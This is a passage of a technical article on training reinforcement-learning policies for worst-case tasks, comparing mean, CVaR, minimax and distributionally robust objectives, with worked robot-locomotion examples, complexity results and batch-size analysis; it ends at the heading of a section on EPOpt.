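# Training policies for the worst tasks: distributionally robust and minimax methods, and the relaxations that make them workable

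## Average, tail and worst-case objectives for policies that face many tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule (now usually a neural network) that turns what an agent observes into its next action. The agent collects rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise their sum, the *return*. Few robots work in the single fixed environment that textbook treatments assume. A four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation may carry nothing one day and eight kilograms the next, over dry concrete or wet vinyl. A *task* is one environment the policy may face, in this example a combination of load and floor friction. The *task distribution* gives the probability that training draws each task.

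One policy will do better on some tasks than on others, so whoever trains it must first decide how to combine its returns into a single number to maximise. The usual choice is the average, which is easy to optimise and often right, but a policy can have a high average while failing completely on a few rare, hard tasks. The alternatives have their own drawbacks, but they put more weight on those tasks, and the most extreme counts only the task where the policy does worst.

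### Two ways to train on many tasks

*Domain randomisation* means training one policy across simulators with randomly varied parameters, so that it works on a new one without further learning. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the simulator draws new values for parameters such as mass, sensor noise or lighting at the start of every episode, and the policy is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting value estimates are roughly averages over the range. Such training now takes little time or hardware. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 8,192 simulated copies of a commercial quadruped in parallel and had a walking policy after 250 million steps, which took about 11 minutes on one consumer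 graphics card. But an average over the range can be high while the policy fails at one end of it, so Danesh and colleagues are too generous when they write that such a policy will be able to perform in the real environment if the random range covers the real parameters.

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy to adapt to a new task from a few episodes of experience. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023), the policy faces the same hidden task for several episodes, and its input includes the history of states, actions and rewards so far. A robot that slips in its first steps can infer a wet floor from that history and shorten its stride. Other methods adapt by taking a few gradient steps on the early experience. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats domain randomisation as the case in which the policy gets no adaptation data. One expression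 for a policy's loss on a task therefore covers both meta-reinforcement learning and domain randomisation, and everything below applies to both.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a policy walks 100 metres on 99 tasks out of 100 and falls at the first step on the last one. Its average is 99 metres. A more careful policy that walks 98 metres on every task has a lower average, but it may still be better if a fall does serious harm, which distance walked does not measure. Greenberg and colleagues give driving and medical treatment as applications where failure is serious. They argue that a car should be safe on every type of road, even if it then drives more cautiously than necessary on some. They also argue that poor results for 10% of clients may put off the others, however good the average is. Qu and colleagues mention damage to robots as another consequence of failure.

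Naik and colleagues document such failures on a physical machine. They tested two policies on carpet and on a wet vinyl sheet, with ten trials each. Both policies had trained with random masses and limb lengths, but only one had also trained with random friction. They performed nearly the same on carpet. On wet vinyl, the policy trained at fixed friction fell in three trials and the other in none. This difference could be due to chance. If the two policies were equally prone to falling, the fixed-friction policy would account for all three falls about one time in ten. The contrast was much larger in an indoor facility that imitates the lunar surface, where a policy trained without any randomisation walked well on the flat but fell in nine of ten trials across an incline.

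Tests in simulation may not reveal that a policy will fail on a real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a policy trained without randomisation survived about as often as the randomised ones in a simulator with the disturbances switched off, but on the physical bicycle it vibrated strongly and fell at once. Danesh and colleagues describe failures that occur when the designer picks the wrong randomisation range. If the simulated payload is heavier than the real one, the robot may carry its body too high and tip over. If the simulated floor is too grippy, the robot relies on traction that the real floor does not provide. They call these failures "invisible to standard return-based validation in simulation", though they give no failure rates.

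Most of these falls come from conditions that training left out or got wrong, so the first remedy is a better task distribution rather than a different objective. The policy that stayed upright on wet vinyl also maximised an average, but over a wider set of floors. Worst-case training addresses a different failure, in which the distribution includes the hard task but so rarely that failing at it barely lowers the average.

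### Four objectives

Let $p$ be the task distribution, and let $\ell_\tau(\theta)$ be the expected loss on task $\tau$ of the policy with parameters $\theta$. In control, the loss is normally the negative return.

The *mean objective* minimises the average loss over tasks:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\,[\ell_\tau(\theta)].$$

The *minimax objective* minimises the largest expected loss over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of all tasks considered:

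$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}} \; \ell_\tau(\theta).$$

Between the two lies *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. If $v_\alpha(\theta)$ is the loss that only a share $\alpha$ of tasks reach or exceed, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\,[\ell_\tau(\theta)\mid \ell_\tau(\theta)\ge v_\alpha(\theta)].$$

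With $\alpha=1$ every task counts and CVaR is the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. (With a short list of tasks the boundary of the tail may cut through one of them, and that task then counts with the fraction that belongs to the tail.)

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) takes a different starting point. It leaves the losses alone and doubts the distribution. The designer chooses an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{U}(p)$ of task distributions, and training minimises the largest expected loss over that set:

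$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{q\in\mathcal{U}(p)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\,[\ell_\tau(\theta)].$$

The set of distributions determines the objective. If it contains only $p$, the objective is the mean loss. If it contains every distribution over the tasks, the objective is minimax, because no weighted average can exceed the largest loss, and putting all the weight on the worst task attains it. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) studies a set between these extremes, the distributions within a fixed $\chi^2$ divergence of $p$, a measure that grows with the squared change in each probability. Qu and colleagues also list a version in which the set is a finite collection of groups.

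The mean objective depends on every probability in $p$, while the minimax objective depends only on which tasks are in the set. This makes minimax attractive when the probabilities are unknown. But a single unusual task at the edge of the range can decide the outcome, and a task that no policy can solve makes all policies look equally bad.

### Ten tasks and two policies

An example with invented numbers shows the differences. The robot carries one of five loads over a dry or a wet floor, which gives ten tasks, each with probability 0.1. The return is the expected number of metres walked in an episode. Policy A has a fast gait, while policy B walks slowly with a lowered body.

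| Task | Load | Floor | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 kg | dry | 98 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 kg | dry | 96 | 79 |
| 3 | 4 kg | dry | 95 | 78 |
| 4 | 6 kg | dry | 92 | 75 |
| 5 | 8 kg | dry | 88 | 72 |
| 6 | 0 kg | wet | 94 | 76 |
| 7 | 2 kg | wet | 90 | 74 |
| 8 | 4 kg | wet | 85 | 70 |
| 9 | 6 kg | wet | 22 | 56 |
| 10 | 8 kg | wet | 20 | 10 |
| **Mean** | | | **78** | **67** |
| **Worst 20%** | | | **21** | **33** |
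| **Minimum** | | | **20** | **10** |

The returns over the ten tasks add up to 780 for policy A and 670 for policy B, so the means are 78 and 67. Tasks 9 and 10 are the worst 20% for both policies, so the tail averages are (22 + 20)/2 = 21 for policy A and (56 + 10)/2 = 33 for policy B. Policy A has the higher mean and the higher minimum (20 versus 10), but policy B has the higher tail average.

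In this table, policy B is better for $\alpha$ between about 0.13 and 0.36, and policy A is better on either side, so changing $\alpha$ in one direction does not steadily shift the choice from bold policies to careful ones. Someone who trains for the single worst task because they care about the tail would pick policy A, gaining 10 metres on task 10 but losing 34 metres on task 9.

### Why CVaR is a form of DRO

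CVaR looks like a statement about losses (average the worst ones) and DRO like a statement about distributions (prepare for the worst one). For a suitable ambiguity set they are the same thing. Number the tasks $1,\dots,N$, with probabilities $p_i$ and losses $\ell_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i \;:\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i=1,\;\; 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

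CVaR at $\alpha$ is DRO over all distributions that raise no task's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. Levy and colleagues state this for $N$ equally likely training examples, where each example's probability is capped at $1/(\alpha N)$, and *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the cap $p_i/\alpha$ for unequal probabilities $p_i$.

This holds because an adversary maximizing the average loss within the caps would raise the weight of the task with the largest loss to its cap, then do the same for the task with the second largest, and continue until the weights add up to 1. Each weight is $1/\alpha$ times the task's original probability, so the weights reach 1 when the chosen tasks have a total probability of $\alpha$ under $p$. The chosen tasks are therefore the worst share $\alpha$, and the weighted sum is their average loss. No other choice gives a larger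 sum, because shifting weight from a task inside this tail to one outside it replaces a loss with one that is no larger.

In the table, $\alpha=0.2$ lets the adversary multiply each task's probability by at most five, from 0.1 to 0.5. Putting half the weight on task 9 and half on task 10 reproduces the averages of 21 and 33 metres.

The same problem has a second form, which Levy and colleagues also give:

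$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\big[\max(\ell_\tau-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The extra number $\eta$ is a threshold, and only losses above it contribute to the expectation. For policy A the losses on tasks 9 and 10 are −22 and −20. With $\eta=-22$, only task 10's loss exceeds the threshold, by 2, and the formula gives −22 + 5 × 0.1 × 2 = −21, as before. This form replaces the adversary's search for the worst distribution with an ordinary minimisation over one additional variable.

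The identity also gives $\alpha$ a practical meaning. CVaR at 0.2 is an upper bound on the average loss at any site where no task comes up more than five times as often as in training. If tasks 9 and 10 each make up 30% of a site's work and the other eight tasks 5% each, policy A averages 49.5 metres and policy B 50, so policy A's lead shrinks from 11 metres to 0.5. A designer who may face such a site can use the tail objective to hedge against a wrong task distribution, even without any particular dislike of risk.

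The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that have probability zero in training. The cap is a multiple of $p_i$, so these tasks also have probability zero under every allowed $q$. No choice of $\alpha$ would have helped the quadruped that trained only on flat ground and then encountered an incline.

Papers differ on whether $\alpha$ denotes the tail fraction or its complement. Qu and colleagues write CVaR$_\alpha$ for the worst $1-\alpha$ of tasks, and *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) accordingly puts the cap at $p/(1-\alpha)$. In this notation, $\alpha = 0.95$ means a tail fraction of 0.05.

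### Which task, and what happens in it

So far the only uncertainty has been about which task comes up. Outcomes also vary by chance within a single task. On the same wet floor with the same load, the robot slips in one episode and gets through the next. One can also apply CVaR to this variation within a task, and much of the earlier literature did.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved the counterpart of the identity above for a single Markov decision process, an environment in which each action leads to the next state with a certain probability. They showed that the CVaR of an episode's total cost equals the expected cost under the worst errors in those transition probabilities, subject to a limit on the errors. An error at step $t$ multiplies the probability of a transition by a factor $\delta_t$, and the product of these factors along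 any course of events must not exceed $1/\alpha$. Because the probability of an episode is a product of transition probabilities, the errors can multiply it by at most $1/\alpha$, the same cap that applied to tasks above. If the simulated robot falls in 1% of episodes, planning for CVaR at 0.05 means planning as if it may fall in 20% of them.

Greenberg and colleagues cite this result as a motive for applying CVaR to tasks, but there it holds only by analogy, since their objective treats the two kinds of chance differently. They first average the return over the episodes of each task and then take the CVaR over tasks:

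$$\max_\theta \; \mathrm{CVaR}^{\alpha}_{\tau}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau]\,\big],$$

where $R$ is the random return and CVaR now averages the lowest values. Consider a policy that on every task walks 100 metres in nine episodes out of ten and falls at the first step in the tenth. Its expected return is 90 metres on every task, so its CVaR over tasks is 90 for any $\alpha$, the same as for a policy that walks exactly 90 metres every time. The CVaR over episodes at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0 for the first policy and 90 for the second.

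A policy that is robust across tasks can therefore still have bad luck within a task. Guarding against a single fall requires measuring the tail over episodes or penalizing falls more heavily in the reward. The two kinds of risk also differ technically, because a policy can change how likely a fall is but not how often the floor is wet.

### The case for the average

The mean objective is correct for an owner who runs many robots and cares about their total performance, provided that the reward includes the true cost of every failure, such as a broken robot, and the task distribution matches the one the policy will face. Both conditions are hard to meet. Qu and colleagues note that the distribution is mostly uniform by default, so it reflects the designer's convenience more than how often robots encounter wet floors. Still, where possible, correcting the reward or the distribution directly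 may work better than compensating through $\alpha$.

Penalizing failure in the reward can make a policy cautious even without a tail objective. Naik and colleagues trained a third policy on slopes of up to 20 degrees, with a penalty for falls and the usual average objective. When crossing the incline, the robot either walked to the end or stopped midway and stood still, which avoided a fall but left the task unfinished. They suggest it may have stopped because the policy had learned in simulation to avoid the penalty.

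Another argument for the mean is that, when losses cannot be negative, a low enough mean loss rules out a very bad tail. The cap $q_i\le p_i/\alpha$ implies that CVaR is at most the mean loss divided by $\alpha$. For example, if loss is the shortfall from 100 metres, a policy with an average shortfall of 2 metres has an average shortfall of at most 10 metres over its worst 20% of tasks. The bound is loose for small $\alpha$, though, and hardly constrains the tail of a policy with an average shortfall of 22 metres, like policy A.

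When policies are less than excellent, robustness can reduce average return, but it doesn't always. Greenberg and colleagues built a navigation problem with a short route over a slippery bridge and a longer, safe one. Policies trained with standard meta-reinforcement learning took the bridge and, on rare occasions, fell into the abyss. Those trained with the CVaR methods, with $\alpha=0.01$, took the longer route, which made every trip slower. In 18 experiments on simulated running and walking, their main method, which draws hard tasks more often in training, raised the average return over the worst 5% of tasks every time and slightly raised the overall average in five.

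*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) tests five CVaR policies, with $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.75, and one policy trained by a standard method for the mean in eight environments that differed from training. In four of them, including those with delayed motor commands and rough ground, smaller values of $\alpha$ improved both the mean and the tail. With delayed commands, the policy with $\alpha = 0.05$ achieved nearly twice the mean return of the standard one. An intermediate value, 0.25, did best with altered friction. The standard policy did best in the two environments closest to training. These results fit the view that CVaR protects against a changed distribution but sacrifices some performance when conditions do not shift.

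Training also takes more compute when $\alpha$ is smaller, because fewer randomly sampled tasks fall in the tail. An update that runs the policy on a handful of random tasks will often include none from the worst 5%.

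## Why the worst task cannot be found exactly, and what batch size allows

The worst task is hard to find while a robot policy is in training, because the policy is still changing, the list of tasks is long and time is limited. Without these constraints, it would be easy to find by running the policy many times on every task and comparing the averages.

The tasks usually form a continuum, because parameters such as friction and mass can take any value in a range. A designer can lay a grid over the range, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With a hundred values for each, one parameter gives 100 tasks, two give 10,000 and eight give 10¹⁶. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes simulated robot arms with eight random parameters, the gain and maximum torque of each joint, and notes that these interact in such complex ways that people can no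 longer tell by intuition which combinations are hard.

Each task also takes time to evaluate. The loss $\ell_\tau(\theta)$ is an expectation over episodes, so a decent estimate for one task needs several *rollouts* (runs of the policy in the simulator).

Even a correctly identified worst task may soon stop being the worst, because every update changes the policy. Suppose a policy is a number $x$ and a task is a number $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is $(x-y)^2$. At $x=0.4$ the worst task is $y=1$, with a loss of 0.36. Training on that task alone increases $x$, and once $x$ passes 0.5 the worst task is $y=0$. A rule that always trains on the current worst task therefore pushes $x$ back and forth across 0.5. The minimax policy is $x=0.5$, where the largest loss is 0.25, but $y=0$ and $y=1$ tie for worst there, and training on either one alone moves $x$ away from 0.5.

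### What theory says about min-max problems

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the same function as an example. It defines a solution as a pair $(x,y)$ where no other $x$ lowers the loss at this $y$ and no other $y$ raises it at this $x$. The function $(x-y)^2$ has no such pair, because the best $x$ for any task $y$ is $y$ itself, and at that point every other task has a higher loss. It still has a minimax policy, $x=0.5$, so a min-max problem can have a best policy without having a solution in this sense.

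Min-max problems are manageable when the loss is convex in the policy parameters $x$ and concave in the task parameters $y$. Gradient descent on $x$ then leads to the best policy for a given task, and gradient ascent on $y$ leads to the worst task for a given policy. When the policy is a neural network, the loss is not convex in $x$. When the task parameters are physical, the loss is often not concave in $y$ either, since a robot may fail on very slippery and very sticky floors but do well in between.

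Daskalakis and colleagues proved that without these properties, it is NP-hard to decide whether even an approximate solution exists. They then considered *local* solutions, pairs in which neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $r$. If $r<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes, a local solution always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PPAD, a class that also includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game. The typical PPAD problem is to start from one end of a path in an enormous graph of directed paths and loops, and find another end. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that is fast in general.

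Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a limit that does not depend on unproven assumptions about PPAD. An algorithm that learns about the loss only by computing its value and gradient at chosen points must, in the worst case, make a number of queries exponential in at least one of $1/\varepsilon$, the number of dimensions, the steepest slope of the function, or $L$. By comparison, finding an approximate local minimum of an ordinary loss takes on the order of $L/\varepsilon$ queries.

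The gap exists because gradient descent with small steps keeps lowering the loss, so it cannot return to an earlier point and must eventually slow down. When one side descends while the other ascends, no quantity has to fall steadily, and the two can cycle.

The 2020 proof does not cover the robot case because it relies on joint constraints, under which the permitted values of $y$ depend on $x$, whereas the range of floor friction does not depend on the policy's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem is also PPAD-hard when $x$ and $y$ range independently over a cube. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that an algorithm in the same setting needs exponentially many queries, even with unlimited computation between them. *The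 Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

When each side chooses only one number, the known limit is much milder. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy raises this bound only tenfold.

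These theorems show that no algorithm is fast on every smooth function, but not that any particular robot problem is hard. The functions in the proofs encode difficult graph puzzles, and nobody has shown that a walking robot's loss contains such a puzzle. The theorems are also about pairs in which neither side can improve, while someone training a robot needs only a policy whose largest loss is low.

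The problem becomes easier if the adversary chooses weights over a finite list of tasks instead of choosing a single task. The weighted loss is linear in the weights and therefore concave in them. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of queries is then enough to find an appropriate local solution, even if the loss is not convex in the policy. In the example, weights of one half on $y=0$ and $y=1$ make $x=0.5$ the best policy, and at that policy no other weights raise the loss.

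In other respects practice is harder than the theory, which assumes exact values and gradients. Reinforcement learning has only noisy returns and often no gradient with respect to mass or friction.

### How much of the tail a random batch covers

The usual way around the search is to run the policy on a batch of $B$ tasks drawn at random and treat the worst of them as a stand-in for the worst task overall. How good the stand-in is follows from elementary probability. Let $\delta$ be the share of tasks that count as worst. One draw misses them with probability $1-\delta$, and $B$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-\delta)^B$, so

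$$P(\text{the batch includes one of the worst } \delta)=1-(1-\delta)^B.$$

With $B=16$ and $\delta=0.01$, the probability that a batch contains at least one task from the worst 1% is $1-0.99^{16}\approx 0.15$, so about six batches out of seven contain none. Raising this probability to 95% requires 299 tasks, and as a rule of thumb the number required is about $3/\delta$.

The position of the worst draw follows from the same formula. Rank all tasks from worst to best and let $u$ be the share of tasks that are worse than the worst one in the batch. This share exceeds a given value $t$ exactly when all $B$ draws miss the worst $t$, so its average is

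$$\mathbb{E}[u]=\int_0^1(1-t)^B\,dt=\frac{1}{B+1}.$$

In a batch of 16, the apparent worst case lies on average at the worst 5.9% of tasks.

| Batch size | Chance of including one of the worst 1% | One of the worst 0.1% | One of the worst 0.01% | Average position of the worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.2% | worst 5.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | worst 0.99% |
| 299 | 95% | 26% | 2.9% | worst 0.33% |
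| 4,096 | almost 100% | 98% | 34% | worst 0.024% |
| 24,576 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 91% | worst 0.004% |

These formulas do not depend on the number of parameters, so random sampling reaches the worst 1% as easily with eight parameters as with one. It therefore remains usable when there are too many parameters for a grid. But the guarantee concerns a share of the tasks, not the size of the loss. If a policy walks well everywhere except in a small region that holds 0.01% of the tasks, a batch of 299 will probably contain no task from that region.

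Training on a tail instead of a single worst task leads to a similar shortage. Keeping the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a batch leaves $\alpha B$ tasks, which is just one when $B=20$ and $\alpha=0.05$. In 36% of such batches, no task belongs to the true worst 5%, so the filter keeps an easier one. In another 26%, at least two tasks belong there, and the filter discards all but one.

Larger samples help, but most of the simulated episodes then go unused in training. One experiment in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) ran the policy in 100 random environments each round and trained on only the 10 episodes with the lowest rewards. Training on $B$ tasks from the worst fraction $\alpha$ requires running about $B/\alpha$ tasks. Qu and colleagues avoid most of these runs by predicting which tasks are hard. Greenberg and colleagues draw hard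 tasks more often, which also counters the extra noise from updating on so few episodes.

### Unlucky episodes that look like hard tasks

The coverage formulas assume that running a task once reveals how hard it is. In the experiment with 100 environments, each got a single episode, so a low reward could mean either a hard environment or bad luck.

Suppose that 95 of 100 tasks are ordinary and five are hard. The robot falls at the first step in 10% of episodes on ordinary tasks and 60% on hard ones. One episode per task then gives an average of 9.5 falls on ordinary tasks and 3 on hard ones. If a filter keeps the worst ten episodes, about three quarters of them will therefore come from ordinary tasks on which the robot was unlucky. With ten episodes per task, the filter would select nearly all the hard tasks, but this would require ten times as much data.

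If returns follow bell curves, a simple formula gives the extent of the problem. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of expected returns between tasks, $\sigma_E^2$ the variance between episodes of the same task, and $k$ the number of episodes averaged per task. When a task scores below the overall mean, the fraction of that shortfall that reflects the task itself is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2/k}.$$

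If mean returns vary as much across tasks as returns vary across episodes of one task, then with one episode per task, on average half of a task's apparent weakness is real and the rest is bad luck. Running four episodes per task raises the real share to 80%. But a budget of 100 episodes then covers only 25 tasks, and the chance of including one of the worst 1% drops from 63% to 22%.

Selection on single episodes, however, estimates the CVaR of returns pooled over tasks and episodes, which may suit someone who wants to avoid every kind of fall. It becomes a problem when the stated aim is to do well on hard tasks but most of the training data come from unlucky episodes on easy ones.

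### Why the tail looks better in a small batch

Even with noiseless losses, the CVaR computed within a batch is too low on average. Levy and colleagues trace this to the form of CVaR that takes a minimum over the threshold $\eta$. The true value requires one $\eta$ for all tasks. A calculation within a batch picks the $\eta$ that gives the lowest value for that batch. Write $\hat g(\eta)$ for the expression inside that minimum, computed on a random batch. Then

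$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\eta \hat g(\eta)\big]\;\le\;\min_\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g(\eta)\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha,$$

because a separate choice for every batch can only lower the average.

For example, suppose a policy fails with loss 1 on 5% of tasks and has loss 0 on the rest. Its true CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ is 1. A batch of 20 keeps only the worst task, which is a failure in 64% of batches, so the average estimate is 0.64. A batch of 2,000 keeps the worst 100 tasks, and the average estimate rises to about 0.96. Tail losses logged during training are therefore too low when the batch is small, and comparing two methods that used different batch sizes can mislead.

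Levy and colleagues bounded the error. For independent draws and losses between 0 and $\ell_{\max}$,

$$0\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big]\le c\,\ell_{\max}\min\Big\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha B}}\Big\},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha$ is the value within a batch and $c$ is a constant. What counts is $\alpha B$, the number of tasks in the tail of the batch. With one task there, the bound is nearly empty, and with 100 it is ten times smaller. The example above behaves in just this way, with errors of 0.36 and 0.04, and all-or-nothing losses of this kind are the worst case for which Levy and colleagues show that the rate cannot improve.

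A better bound holds if the loss changes gradually along the ranking from best task to worst. If moving past a share $u$ of the tasks in this ranking changes the loss by at most $Su$, the error is at most of order $S/B$ for any $\alpha$. For example, if losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest of $B$ sampled losses averages $B/(B+1)$, which is $1/(B+1)$ below the true maximum. For CVaR, the loss only has to change gradually near the edge of the tail. A robot that either completes its course or falls at the start may well violate this condition.

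Neither bound requires the loss to be convex, but both assume that each draw's loss is known exactly. Episode noise pushes the estimate in the opposite direction, because the filter selects high losses, including those that are high by chance, which makes the tail look worse than it is. The two errors can cancel in a particular experiment, but there is no reason to expect this.

A large batch is the obvious cure for the bias. Levy and colleagues also analysed a cheaper one, a *multilevel Monte Carlo* estimator, which usually draws a small batch and occasionally a very large one. It works as follows:

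1. Compute the tail gradient on a base batch of $n_0$ examples.
2. Draw a random level $J$, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on up to a maximum level, which takes the remaining probability.
3. Draw $2^J n_0$ examples in total, including the base batch. Compute the tail gradient on all of them, and subtract the average of the gradients on the two halves. The difference estimates how much the answer changes when the batch doubles.
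4. Divide this difference by the probability of the level drawn, and add it to the gradient from step 1.

Dividing each correction by the probability of drawing its level makes up for the rarity of the high levels. On average, the corrections for successive doublings then add up to give the same expectation as a gradient from the largest batch. With $n_0=10$ and nine levels, the largest batch has 5,120 examples, but the average update draws only 100. The drawback is variance, because the top level is drawn on average once in 256 updates and its correction is then multiplied by 256.

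For convex losses, this estimator finds a policy whose CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Levy and colleagues proved that no method can do better in the worst case. Training for the mean takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations, so training for the worst 1% of tasks ($\alpha = 0.01$) may take a hundred times as many.

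Small batches worked better in their experiments than the theory suggested. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and a digit set that mixed 60,000 handwritten images with 600 typed ones. Almost every batch size above 10 came close to the best attainable objective. The table gives the time to get within 2% of the best training loss for a DRO objective with a $\chi^2$ penalty.

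| Gradient estimate | ImageNet | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 10 | 850 minutes | not reached |
| Batch of 50 | 116 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Batch of 5,000 | 16.5 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| All data | 380 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Multilevel, base batch of 10 | not reached | not reached |

The estimator with the best guarantee did worst because of its variance. The small batches did well even though their bias was about as large as predicted. Levy and colleagues found that minimising the biased objective gave a classifier closer than they had expected to the one that minimises the true objective. Underestimating the tail does little harm if it lowers the scores of good and bad classifiers by similar amounts.

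Compared with training for the mean, DRO cut the loss on the worst digit subgroup by 17.5 to 27% and left the average almost no worse. On ImageNet it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. These results are encouraging for batches of 50, but a linear classifier with exact losses is a much easier case than a neural policy that gets one noisy episode per task.

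### Why many small batches do not add up to a large one

A hundred updates with 20 tasks each sample about as many of the worst tasks as one update with 2,000, but they select them less accurately. In both cases, about 20 of the 2,000 tasks belong to the worst 1%. If each small batch keeps its worst task, about 64 of the 100 tasks kept belong to the true worst 5%, compared with about 96 if one batch of 2,000 keeps its worst 100.

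Averaging over more updates doesn't repair this. When each batch keeps its worst task, a task that has a share $u$ of all tasks below it receives an average weight of

$$w(u)=B(1-u)^{B-1}.$$

For $B=20$, the weight is 20 at the worst task, 7.5 at the task 5% of the way up from the worst, and 2.7 at the task 10% of the way up. CVaR at 0.05 gives a weight of 20 to every task in the worst 5% and zero to the rest. More updates or a smaller learning rate reduce the random variation around $w(u)$, but training still converges towards the objective with these weights.

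The small batches could be combined into a larger one if the policy did not change between them. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) note in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that storing enough experience before each update is equivalent to running more environments at once. This needs more storage and time. Reusing returns from before an update needs less of both, but those returns come from an older policy that may have had different weaknesses.

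Another way to combine batches is to keep the threshold $\eta$ from one update to the next and train it together with the policy. For a given $\eta$, the CVaR objective is an ordinary average, so small batches give an unbiased gradient. Levy and colleagues' worst-case bound for this approach grows with $1/\alpha^2$ instead of $1/\alpha$, a factor of 20 at $\alpha=0.05$. In reinforcement learning, the threshold must also adjust as the policy's losses fall.

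### What thousands of parallel simulations change

Batches for simulated walking are now typically larger than 16 or 20 tasks. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Amazon's robotics group FAR trained humanoid robots in thousands of parallel environments on one consumer graphics card, with random dynamics, rough ground and pushes. Beukman and colleagues used 24,576 environments for difficult robotics tasks. For Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world with automatically generated tasks, they used more than a million environments on 128 graphics processors. If every environment holds a different task, batches of this size almost certainly include some of the worst 1% of tasks, and filtering 24,576 tasks to the worst 5% still leaves more than 1,200.

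Large batches also help ordinary training. Beukman and colleagues studied PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting data with the current policy and updating the policy on those data. With too little data per round, the policy kept moving around a good solution without settling on it. In Kinetix, the largest runs kept improving up to a trillion simulation steps, while the usual set-up, with 512 times fewer environments, stopped improving before ten billion. Beukman and colleagues measured average success on a random sample of tasks, so the result does not show that performance on the worst tasks improved as well.

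Running more environments does not by itself give a good ranking of the tasks. Massively parallel training often runs each environment for only a short stretch between updates, to keep updates frequent. If all environments also start together, one update uses only the beginnings of episodes, the next only a slightly later part, and so on. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) describe this problem in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They start the environments at different points of the episode instead, which improved training and made additional environments more useful. However, each update still contains few complete returns. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each update uses 20 steps from each environment, one return spans 50 versions of the policy.

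PPO also splits the collected data into smaller portions for its gradient steps. Beukman and colleagues got better results in robotics with portions of 16,384 simulation steps than with portions of 98,304. A tail filter has to rank the tasks before this split, because ranking them within each portion would bring back some of the small-batch bias.

Taking the single worst result can become less useful as the batch grows. The lowest of 24,576 noisy returns is likely to reflect unusually bad luck. It may also come from a task that no policy can solve, since Kinetix generates some of these. The runs with a million environments favoured tasks that the policy solved about half the time, rather than the worst tasks.

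Batches stay small when simulation is slow or training happens on a physical robot. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1% of conditions, a laboratory with one robot has to set up 299 randomly drawn conditions, one after another, and start again when the policy changes.

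## EPOpt: training on the worst share of each batch

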